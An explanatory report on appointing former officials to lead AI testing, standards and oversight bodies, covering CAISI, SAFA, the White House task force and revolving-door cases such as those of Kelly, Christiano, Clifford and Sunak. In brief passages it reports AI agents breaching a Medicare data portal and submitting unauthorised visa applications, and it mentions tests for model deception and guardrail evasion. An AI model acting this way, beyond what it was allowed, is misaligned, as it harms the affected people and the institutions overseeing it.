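# Appointing Former Government Officials to Lead AI Standards and Safety Bodies: Qualifications and Independence

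## What are AI standards and safety bodies, and what does their head decide?

AI standards and safety bodies write technical requirements for the developers of the most capable AI systems, test those systems for dangerous abilities, or enforce rules on the companies that build them. People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time "frontier AI" and the companies that build them "labs". The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the bodies belong to governments and others are private. "Overseer" here means any of these bodies, including a few that can do little more than publish advice.

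Most of these bodies are new, and at least one is still only a plan. Their founders need a head whom governments, the public and the AI labs will all take seriously, and former government officials often come up as candidates. Whether they suit the job depends first on what the head does, which varies a good deal with the body's powers.

### Four kinds of overseer

A standards body writes agreed technical requirements or test methods and usually cannot punish anyone who ignores them. One such body, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), is now working on frontier AI. In June 2026 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits INCITS, invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join an INCITS project on risks specific to the most advanced models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons (*Help Shape Standards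 for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). INCITS works by consensus, so the chair of such a committee can steer the discussion but cannot write the text alone. Labs follow the finished standard voluntarily, or because a customer or a law later requires it.

A government testing institute examines AI models and reports what it finds. The American one is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and in 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, the name most press reports use. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, and its NIST web page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. President Trump had signed an order in September to replace "artificial intelligence" in federal usage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal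 agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of their models, focusing on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. None of its listed functions lets it demand a model from a lab or keep one off the market. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". AISI wants to help establish good practice that could later contribute to formal standards.

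An industry runs and funds a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its members, often under a government agency's supervision. The usual model in the AI debate is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates US brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Frontier AI has no such organisation yet. The closest equivalent is a body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning in September 2026, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which under their plan would have no government agency supervising it.

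A regulator with legal powers can make AI developers comply. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine developers that break the rules. The Australian government announced a similar plan on 10 November 2026. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks, or face "significant penalties". The announcement included neither a draft bill nor a threshold for which companies the law would cover. The plan separates testing from enforcement, so the head of Australia's AI Safety Institute would not decide on fines. The institute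 would assess the models and a new regulator would punish violations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a design for a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026. Going by the passages quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) and ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, it runs roughly like this:

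1. The United States sets up the body as a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, with FINRA as the pattern and the federal government as supervisor. A board of independent technical experts and open-source representatives leads the work.
2. Industry pays most of the bill. Hassabis's reason, which The Straits Times quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), was that the body has to "attract world-class technical talent" and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing.
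3. A set of benchmarks defines a frontier model, and any company that makes one counts as a frontier lab. Start-ups and academics with lesser models stay outside. The body writes the assessment protocols, works with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests that touch national security, and refreshes its tests every quarter.
4. At first, labs share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The tests cover areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and look for signs of deception and for attempts to get round safety guardrails.
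5. Once the protocol has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass it before a lab can deploy it in the US market.

The body would gain real power only when testing became mandatory, and somebody would first have to judge that a test works well enough to justify keeping a product off the market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if testing uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), and that would require just as much judgement.

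Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). About a month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his own proposal, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, while Hassabis would start with industry money and voluntary testing. ITPro questioned why foreign developers would submit to the American body Hassabis proposed, and nobody has really answered. The only incentive is access to the US market, which would apply only once the scheme became mandatory.

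### How the government dropped out

Within about a week, the idea's backers included Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman, Block's Jack Dorsey and Box's Aaron Levie (Fortune, 2026). Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank).

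The plan for federal supervision then stalled. The main account is The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September and based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to Stan's (2026) summary, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. In another summary, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 attributed the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. This is consistent with Gold's (2026) *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, which had relayed ten days earlier that Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. According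 to 李, the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government took any further step.

So the companies went ahead alone. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's essay, but it confirmed little else. Nearly all the more specific claims about SAFA come from one report in The Information, and Stan said her own outlet had not verified that report.

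### What SAFA would and would not do

Under the reported plan, SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write the rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, and certify independent auditors.

The working group had not settled whether SAFA should also test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the government centre that already does some testing. Some members wanted to add tests on top of CAISI's. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported worries in the industry that CAISI lacks the expertise and funding to examine increasingly complex systems.

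The larger gap is enforcement. Nobody has said publicly what SAFA could do to a lab that failed a test or concealed an incident. It is also unclear which companies SAFA would cover. 李 reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably stay out of the first round of evaluations but could come under the standards if their models reached a threshold, which SAFA would set. It is hard to see how a private body with no government agency behind it would hold a company to rules the company had declined to adopt. Hassabis had wanted industry to pay for the body, and without government involvement the founding labs are the obvious source of funding, but no budget or fee formula has become public.

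In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs, which would be writing the rules, of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could coordinate on safety standards, and Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reported that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. A less hostile sceptic, who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum (an earlier safety group that the same three labs founded with Microsoft), told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution.

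The three labs hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had begun to discuss candidates for chief executive, including former officials. As of December 2026, there seems to be no public sign of a launch or confirmation that the plan remains on schedule.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the SAFA report, leaders of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page pledge with Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is close to SAFA's purpose, but the pledge also included Meta. Trump called the commitments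 "morally binding", but they appear to have no legal force, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* observed.

Trump followed the accord on 4 October with a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chairman of the SEC. Ferguson is another of its leaders. In the middle of the month, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force was telling labs to disclose incidents. Its 120 days end in February 2027, so the president may not receive its recommendations for some time.

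Those recommendations could bring back a role for a federal supervisor. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, wrote that Clayton "may permit" industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation. The article covers advice from the Council on Foreign Relations, and it is unclear whether this is the Council's suggestion or White House policy. In *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, the Council says that self-regulation can be effective but that safety and public trust also require the government's involvement.

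### What the head decides

The heads of bodies that test AI models or approve the people who test them have different titles, such as director, chief executive or chair, but they make much the same decisions.

The head decides what to test and how strictly. CAISI has chosen to concentrate on demonstrable risks, but different leadership might spend more of the same budget on deception, which is harder to demonstrate. The head also decides the pass mark, and if the body updated its tests every quarter, as Hassabis wants, the head would have to decide on the pass mark each time.

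The head also decides whether to publish findings. CAISI lists on its website an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An American institute risks little by publishing unfavorable findings about a model like that. But domestic labs hand over their models voluntarily, so the institute could lose access to a lab's next model if it publishes unfavorable findings about the current one. The head has to weigh that risk each time.

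Hiring raises a similar problem, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that make them. Hassabis expects the private sector to supply most of the technical talent. Australia's professional body for technology workers has asked the government to set "clear capability requirements" for independent testers. Until such requirements exist, the head decides who is competent and sets the limit on recruits from the labs.

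Certifying auditors may be the strongest power SAFA would have. The accord commits its signatories to outside audits but doesn't create a body to decide which firms are qualified to do them. If SAFA certified a lenient firm, any lab could hire that firm and truthfully say it had been audited by an approved auditor.

Finally, the head chooses when to confront a lab. Clayton, who runs a temporary task force rather than a testing body, did so after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026. "We immediately told Anthropic" to help the affected entities and patch their systems, he said in an interview that MeriTalk covered in *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force was still considering whether to make incident reports mandatory, so the response depended heavily on his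 and his colleagues' judgment. They also had to know about the incident. The Australian government, by contrast, learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June.

A detailed statute settles many of these decisions in advance. If the law gives a lab a fixed number of hours to report a breach and sets the fine for missing the deadline, a head who would rather let the matter pass has to explain why, perhaps to a court. SAFA would begin without such a statute, and the accord fits on a page. With so few written rules, the head decides what counts as a serious risk or a fair excuse, so choosing the head comes close to choosing the policy.

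A committee like the one at INCITS seems hardly to need an independent chair. It has no powers and its consensus procedure limits what the chair can decide, so a lab would gain little by influencing the chair. Independence seems to matter more at SAFA, because approving auditors matters even without fines. If events followed Hassabis's sequence, the tests written in the voluntary years would also later determine which models a lab could sell in the United States, so the first head would in effect be drafting law.

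### Terms for conflicts of interest

Two terms often come up in arguments about who should hold this kind of discretion. The *revolving door* is the movement of people between a government or overseer and the firms it oversees, as when a lab executive becomes a regulator or a regulator joins a lab. *Regulatory capture* occurs when an overseer serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, and the people involved may sincerely believe that they are doing their job.

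The other terms refer to remedies. A *cooling-off period* is a fixed time after leaving a post during which a person may not take certain jobs or make certain contacts. *Recusal* means standing aside from a decision because of a personal interest in it, for example when a head who once worked for Google leaves a ruling on a Google model to a deputy. *Divestment* means selling a financial interest, such as shares in a lab, so that it cannot influence decisions.

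## Who has been appointed or considered to lead these bodies?

Two directors started and left at CAISI, the American testing centre, between April and July 2026, and it still had no permanent director on 8 November. In September the three labs behind SAFA were considering possible leaders, several of them former officials. A few days later President Trump put a former financial regulator in charge of a new AI task force. Britain and Ireland also filled senior posts that summer and autumn, much more smoothly.

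### The first American institute

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was called under President Biden. Rob Reich, who worked there from April 2024 until just before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, recalled in a talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, that he was roughly its fifth hire. The AI researcher Paul Christiano joined the same day as Reich. In an office that small, each hire brings a large share of both the expertise and the conflicts of interest. By September 2026 Christiano was an adviser to CAISI and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

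### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. By 23 April it had replaced him with Chris Fall, a science administrator.

Accounts conflict on how Fall came to replace Burns. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Fall. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that Commerce had decided to move in a different direction. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relayed a harsher account from The Washington Post, in which the White House realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic and he was then told to resign. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also blamed his ties to Anthropic and reported that he was in the job for four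 days.

A Commerce official acknowledged that the department chose Burns and dropped him almost at once. Accounts differ on whether he had formally started. The department never said on the record that Anthropic was the reason, though that explanation seems plausible.

If the Post was right, the objection was oddly narrow. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, which none of these accounts mentions as a problem, though a general worry about lab employees overseeing their old colleagues would have applied to both companies. In June, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, citing their offensive cyber capabilities. The Burns episode may therefore be better evidence of the administration's relations with Anthropic than of how it handles conflicts of interest.

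### Chris Fall

Fall had spent much of his career in government science. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and taught at the University of Illinois at Chicago before entering government. He spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research, including time as acting chief scientist, and three years in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He was also acting director of ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, and then ran the department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. The career history published by Financial Express lists no AI company. Commerce said he brought "the scientific leadership needed" to evaluate frontier models.

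His work at CAISI soon went beyond evaluation. After the June export controls, Politico reported that Fall was responsible for talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. So the head of CAISI was helping to settle a trade dispute between his own department and a lab whose models CAISI might have to test.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV reported that Commerce and Homeland Security were among the participants but CAISI was not, and described the agency as on the sidelines of some of the administration's biggest AI decisions.

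Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) first reported the resignation on 20 July, and Commerce confirmed it the same day. Officials did not explain why he left, and no one has produced evidence that he was frustrated by CAISI's small role.

### An acting director, and the White House

Arvind Raman became director of NIST on 30 June and, three weeks later, also became acting director of CAISI. Before that, he was dean of engineering at Purdue University.

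Axios reported that in July Commerce expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later the centre still didn't have one, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then it had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. The lack of a permanent director may be why it stopped, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

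Control of the centre seems to have been moving towards the White House. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

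In the same report, a senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when Commerce was replacing Burns with Fall. If the official was right, Fall had to share the management of CAISI for most or all of his short tenure.

The Associated Press described a looser arrangement in November. Two former government officials told it that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these accounts rely on unnamed people, and the White House did not respond to specific questions. The accounts agree on the direction of the change, so something probably did change, but the exact terms are unclear.

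Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the tech industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to run such institutions. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its current allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

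If the director has to share decisions about testing and publication with two White House officials, choosing the director carefully may now do less to protect the centre's independence.

### Sacks, Krishnan and Clayton

The White House has also had its own AI leaders, who set policy but do not test models. In December 2024, President-elect Trump announced that David Sacks, a Silicon Valley investor, would be his "AI and crypto czar". Sriram Krishnan, another venture capitalist, became senior policy adviser on AI. The Associated Press noted that both men's expertise was in technology investment, not the technical evaluation of models.

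Sacks gave up the role in March 2026 and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month. For a while nobody held the czar's post, and several officials shared influence over AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, who had not usually been involved in day-to-day AI policy, helped reopen contact with the company. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council continued the work he had done with Sacks and Krishnan, including a push for federal law to override state AI laws.

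Jay Clayton took over as czar on 4 October and heads the Super Intelligence Force. He was chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and later the US Attorney for the Southern District of New York. He had been Director of National Intelligence only since August, according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026), and he kept that job. He knows self-regulation from the government's side because he led the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

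Trump named three other officials to lead the task force with him:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service.

All four report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News. The task force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

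Before he started, Clayton told CNBC in September that AI was a "national security issue", and he rejected calls to pause development because other countries were carrying on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Sacks had by then backed a slowdown, telling the labs' leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". These remarks suggest that Clayton, the former regulator, was less willing than Sacks, the investor, to slow the companies down.

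Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, objects to the choice of Clayton and Michael. He told the Associated Press that it frames model safety as a security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's presence weakens this objection a little, since his commission enforces consumer protection law. But the person in charge is an intelligence chief, much of whose work is secret.

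### The SAFA shortlist

The labs' working group has considered at least six people for roles at SAFA, according to The Information's September report, which Asianet Newsable summarised:

| Possible role | Person | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Sriram Krishnan | Former venture capitalist and White House AI adviser under Trump |
| Chief executive | Arati Prabhakar | Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Biden |
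| Chair | Condoleezza Rice | Former Secretary of State |
| Chair | David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and venture capitalist |
| Scientific adviser | Beth Barnes | Founder and chief executive of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models |
| Scientific adviser | Paul Christiano | Adviser to CAISI and member of the OpenAI foundation's board |

This is weak evidence about who will get the jobs, because it comes from unnamed people and "considered" could mean anything from a serious conversation to a name on a list. There is no public sign that any of the six had agreed to be a candidate. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when the financial news site Stocktwits asked them about the plan. By early December, no leader appeared to have been publicly named.

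The list is better evidence of what the labs think they need. Both possible chief executives had worked in the White House, one under each of the last two presidents, and Rice served under a third. A body that hopes to win over a divided government would have reason to want people both parties know. The working group may also have wanted someone who could get the government involved again, since some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with it. Barnes and Christiano, the two people on the list best known for technical work on AI safety, appear only as possible advisers.

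Krishnan's case is the most awkward. If he left the White House on schedule, he did so less than three months before he was linked to a job that the labs would fill and probably pay for. That doesn't show that the labs were rewarding him or that he sought the job.

The proposed advisers also have conflicts of interest. METR does the kind of work that SAFA's approved auditors would do, so Barnes could be advising on standards that her own organisation has to meet. Christiano would advise an industry body while also advising the government's testing centre and sitting on the board of one lab's foundation. These overlaps are hard to avoid if SAFA wants advisers who know how to test frontier models, because few people do.

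### Britain and Ireland

On 23 September 2026 the British government announced Jade Leung's appointment as vice-chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She therefore has a senior role at the testing body while advising the government directly. Critics in Washington worry about a similar closeness, though the British government announced its arrangement openly, while the American one was disclosed by unnamed officials.

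In August, the Irish government appointed a chairwoman and board for the country's AI Office, which will coordinate how Ireland implements new EU rules, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The office is separate from the European Commission's AI Office. A board should at least make an overseer less dependent on one person, so losing one member would probably disrupt it less than Fall's resignation disrupted CAISI.

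### What the appointments have in common

The American posts changed hands most often, and the table shows who held them or was about to hold them during 2026.

| Person | Body and post | Previous career | How the tenure ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | CAISI, chosen as director in April | Researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI | Commerce replaced him within days; accounts differ on why |
| Chris Fall | CAISI, director from April | Government science, including the Energy Department's Office of Science | Resigned in July; no public reason |
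| Arvind Raman | CAISI, acting director from July | Dean of engineering at Purdue; director of NIST | Still acting on 8 November |
| David Sacks | White House, AI and crypto czar | Technology investor | Stepped down in March; now co-chairs the president's science council |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House, senior AI policy adviser | Venture capitalist | Left in 2026; the labs then considered him for SAFA |
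| Jay Clayton | Super Intelligence Force, head from October | SEC chairman, US Attorney, Director of National Intelligence | No departure reported |

Burns, who was recruited from the labs, ran the centre for only days, and Fall, a former official, ran it for about three months. Neither served long enough for anyone to judge whether his background helped. Fall's case suggests that a long government career isn't enough to keep a director in the job or to win the agency a place in big decisions, but he was only one director at one small agency, and the administration was rearranging its AI policy throughout his tenure.

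The cause of this instability is unclear. CAISI's budget is small, its role was uncertain and the White House took a growing interest in it, and any of these could make the job hard to fill. All the short tenures in the table were in one government in one year, so they can't show whether AI testing bodies generally have trouble keeping their leaders.

Some of the same people also appear in different roles. Krishnan went from investing to the White House and then onto the labs' list. Christiano has had ties to the government's testing centre and to OpenAI's foundation, and might also advise SAFA. Two people don't make a trend, but the field is small enough that a founder who ruled out everyone with ties to a lab or a recent government job would lose much of this list.

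## Which officials have moved from government to AI companies?

Several people who held public posts in Britain or the United States have joined OpenAI or Anthropic since 2024. Elizabeth Kelly and Paul Christiano raise the most direct question about independence, because both worked at the American centre that tests the labs' models. The others had broader jobs, and several of them now manage a lab's relations with governments. No public evidence shows that any of them did a company a favour in office in return for a job, but few of these moves had a published official review, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to rule it out.

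| Person | Public post | Company role | Gap | Known dealings with the company in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute, to February 2025 | Anthropic, head of beneficial deployments | Unclear | Her institute agreed to test Anthropic's models |
| Paul Christiano | Adviser at CAISI, continuing in September 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, board member from September 2026 | None; the roles overlap | Evaluated frontier models; worked at OpenAI earlier |
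| Matt Clifford | Prime minister's AI adviser, to 2025; chair of a research agency, to November 2026 | Anthropic, managing director of international affairs from September 2026 | About a year from the first post; none from the second | Worked on a summit that Anthropic attended |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister, to July 2024 | Anthropic, senior adviser from October 2025 | 15 months | One roundtable |
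| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff, to May 2024 | Anthropic, external affairs from May 2025 | One year | One meeting, as an observer |
| George Osborne | Chancellor, to 2016 | OpenAI, head of OpenAI for Countries from December 2025 | Nine years | None known |
| Paul Nakasone | Director, National Security Agency, to February 2024 | OpenAI, board member from June 2024 | Four months | None known |
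| Tino Cuéllar | Co-leader of a California AI working group in 2025 | Anthropic, trustee from January 2026 and executive from August | About a year or less | His group's study informed a law that covers Anthropic |

### Elizabeth Kelly and Paul Christiano

Elizabeth Kelly ran the US AI Safety Institute for its first year. In that time, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, Insurance Journal (2025) reported when she left. At Anthropic, she now "works to ensure that AI benefits all humanity", according to Concordia's short biography *Elizabeth Kelly*.

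She is the only person in the table who led a body that tested the company she later joined. The institute made the same kind of agreement with OpenAI as with Anthropic, which weakens any suggestion that Anthropic got special treatment, and her new job title doesn't suggest lobbying. Still, Anthropic had an interest in how strictly her institute tested its models, and there seems to be no published official assessment of whether her move created a conflict of interest.

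Unlike the others, Christiano took a company role without leaving the government. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made him its head of AI safety, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported his return to OpenAI on 9 September.

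The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, described him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI. A footnote to its announcement said that in that job he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from "all model evaluations". The second recusal makes sense, since an unfavourable evaluation of a rival's model could also help OpenAI. But evaluating models is the centre's main work, and the foundation cited his experience of it as a reason for appointing him. The government has therefore kept an adviser who can't help with much of the centre's work. It is also unclear whether a general testing standard, which would apply to OpenAI and other developers, counts as a matter related to OpenAI.

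Christiano sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a model's release, according to a passage from OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general quoted by a commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). CAISI has no such power, so on paper Christiano gained more authority over OpenAI by joining its board than he had as a government evaluator. Another commenter warned that the company could ignore its own governance rules.

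In the statement, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked the world to judge all developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

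Some of Christiano's peers were unhappy with his decision. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that AI companies had "heavily captured" the field of AI safety, and saw the decision as a commitment not to discuss those companies honestly. Others thought that some thoughtful people should work inside powerful institutions, even if that means losing their public voice. Christiano's bleak statement is some evidence against the charge that he would stay silent, but he published it when he arrived, before he had any disagreement with the board to report.

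Readers also asked Christiano about money and old obligations. He replied that he had no OpenAI equity, either then or when he joined NIST. He confirmed that when he left OpenAI in 2021 he signed its standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had not addressed this publicly before. He disputed one reader's account of what the agreement meant in practice. Nobody has shown that it affected his government work, but while someone is evaluating a lab's models, the public would want to know that he had promised not to criticise the lab.

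No senior employee of Britain's AISI or the EU's AI Office appears to have made a comparable move to a lab. Antony Declercq, AISI's former head of institutional strategy, went to RAND Europe, a research institute. The nearest British case is Matt Clifford, who sat on AISI's advisory board.

### Matt Clifford

Clifford, a technology investor, held several posts in British AI policy. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) lists his work as the prime minister's representative to the 2023 AI Safety Summit. He joined AISI's advisory board the day after the summit ended and was still on it in February 2025. He also led the review behind the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised the prime minister on carrying it out.

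The UK's former AI tsar leads Anthropic's work with governments outside North America. The company told The Stack that he would help it keep "productive relationships with governments in every region" (*UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*). He initially planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science, including AI.

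The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later explained what happened in a letter to Parliament. Officials learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July. In August they agreed that he could keep both jobs if he stood aside from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and kept ARIA's information from the company. The news became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister and called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 6 September Clifford decided to resign from ARIA.

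Stan (2026) pointed out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that The Guardian reported senior MPs had pressured Clifford into resigning, while he presented the resignation as his own decision. Clifford said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work.

The arrangement failed because MPs would not accept the appearance of a conflict, although nobody accused Matt Clifford of misusing information. Officials had apparently misjudged how MPs would react, and may also have relied too much on recusal. Tom Darling, who runs the campaign group The New Contract, argued in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that Clifford, as ARIA's chair, could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. He counted at least four start-ups that Anthropic had bought in 2026. Clifford could recuse himself from a decision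 about a company and still know a lot about it from earlier meetings.

McDonald let him stay until 6 November under tighter terms. During that time, ARIA could not form a partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards. Onwurah had also asked whether any conflict is too serious for recusal to manage. McDonald promised to review the department's procedures but didn't answer that question directly.

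### The letter on Rishi Sunak

The record for Sunak is much fuller. Former British ministers had to ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) for advice before taking a new job, and the committee published its letters. *Business Appointment Application* (2025) is ACOBA's letter to Sunak about Anthropic, written in September 2025, 14 months after he stopped being prime minister.

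Sunak described the job as paid and part-time. He would give Anthropic's leaders his view of economic and geopolitical trends, much like an internal think tank, and would have no contact with the British government. He promised to donate his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up. Anthropic had approached him after he stepped down as leader of the opposition. He thought his background in finance and technology suited him to the role more than his time in office did.

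The committee considered three risks.

The first concern was that the job might look like a reward. As prime minister, Sunak had launched the AI Safety Institute and driven the 2023 summit, and the committee accepted that such policies could have benefited a company like Anthropic. But his recorded contact with the company was slight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a roundtable with him in May 2023, and the two sides may have met at large events. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically rather than the whole sector. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

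That reasoning works better for a large industry than for frontier AI, which consists of a few companies. A policy for the whole sector can greatly affect each of them, so it is less reassuring that Sunak never made a decision about Anthropic alone. The conclusion still seems fair, because no available evidence suggests that he had the job in mind when he made those policies.

The second risk was inside information, since a prime minister sees sensitive material on nearly everything. The committee thought most of it had lost value after 14 months and a change of government, but could not be sure that all of it had.

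The third issue was access to government. Anthropic has a strong interest in how Britain regulates AI, and the committee saw a "reasonable concern" that people would think the company was buying influence. It wrote that if Sunak made any approach to the government on Anthropic's behalf, nothing could remove the suspicion of lobbying.

It therefore set five conditions:

1. He must not use or disclose privileged information from his time in office.
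2. He must not lobby the government for Anthropic, or use his contacts there to influence policy or win business for the company.
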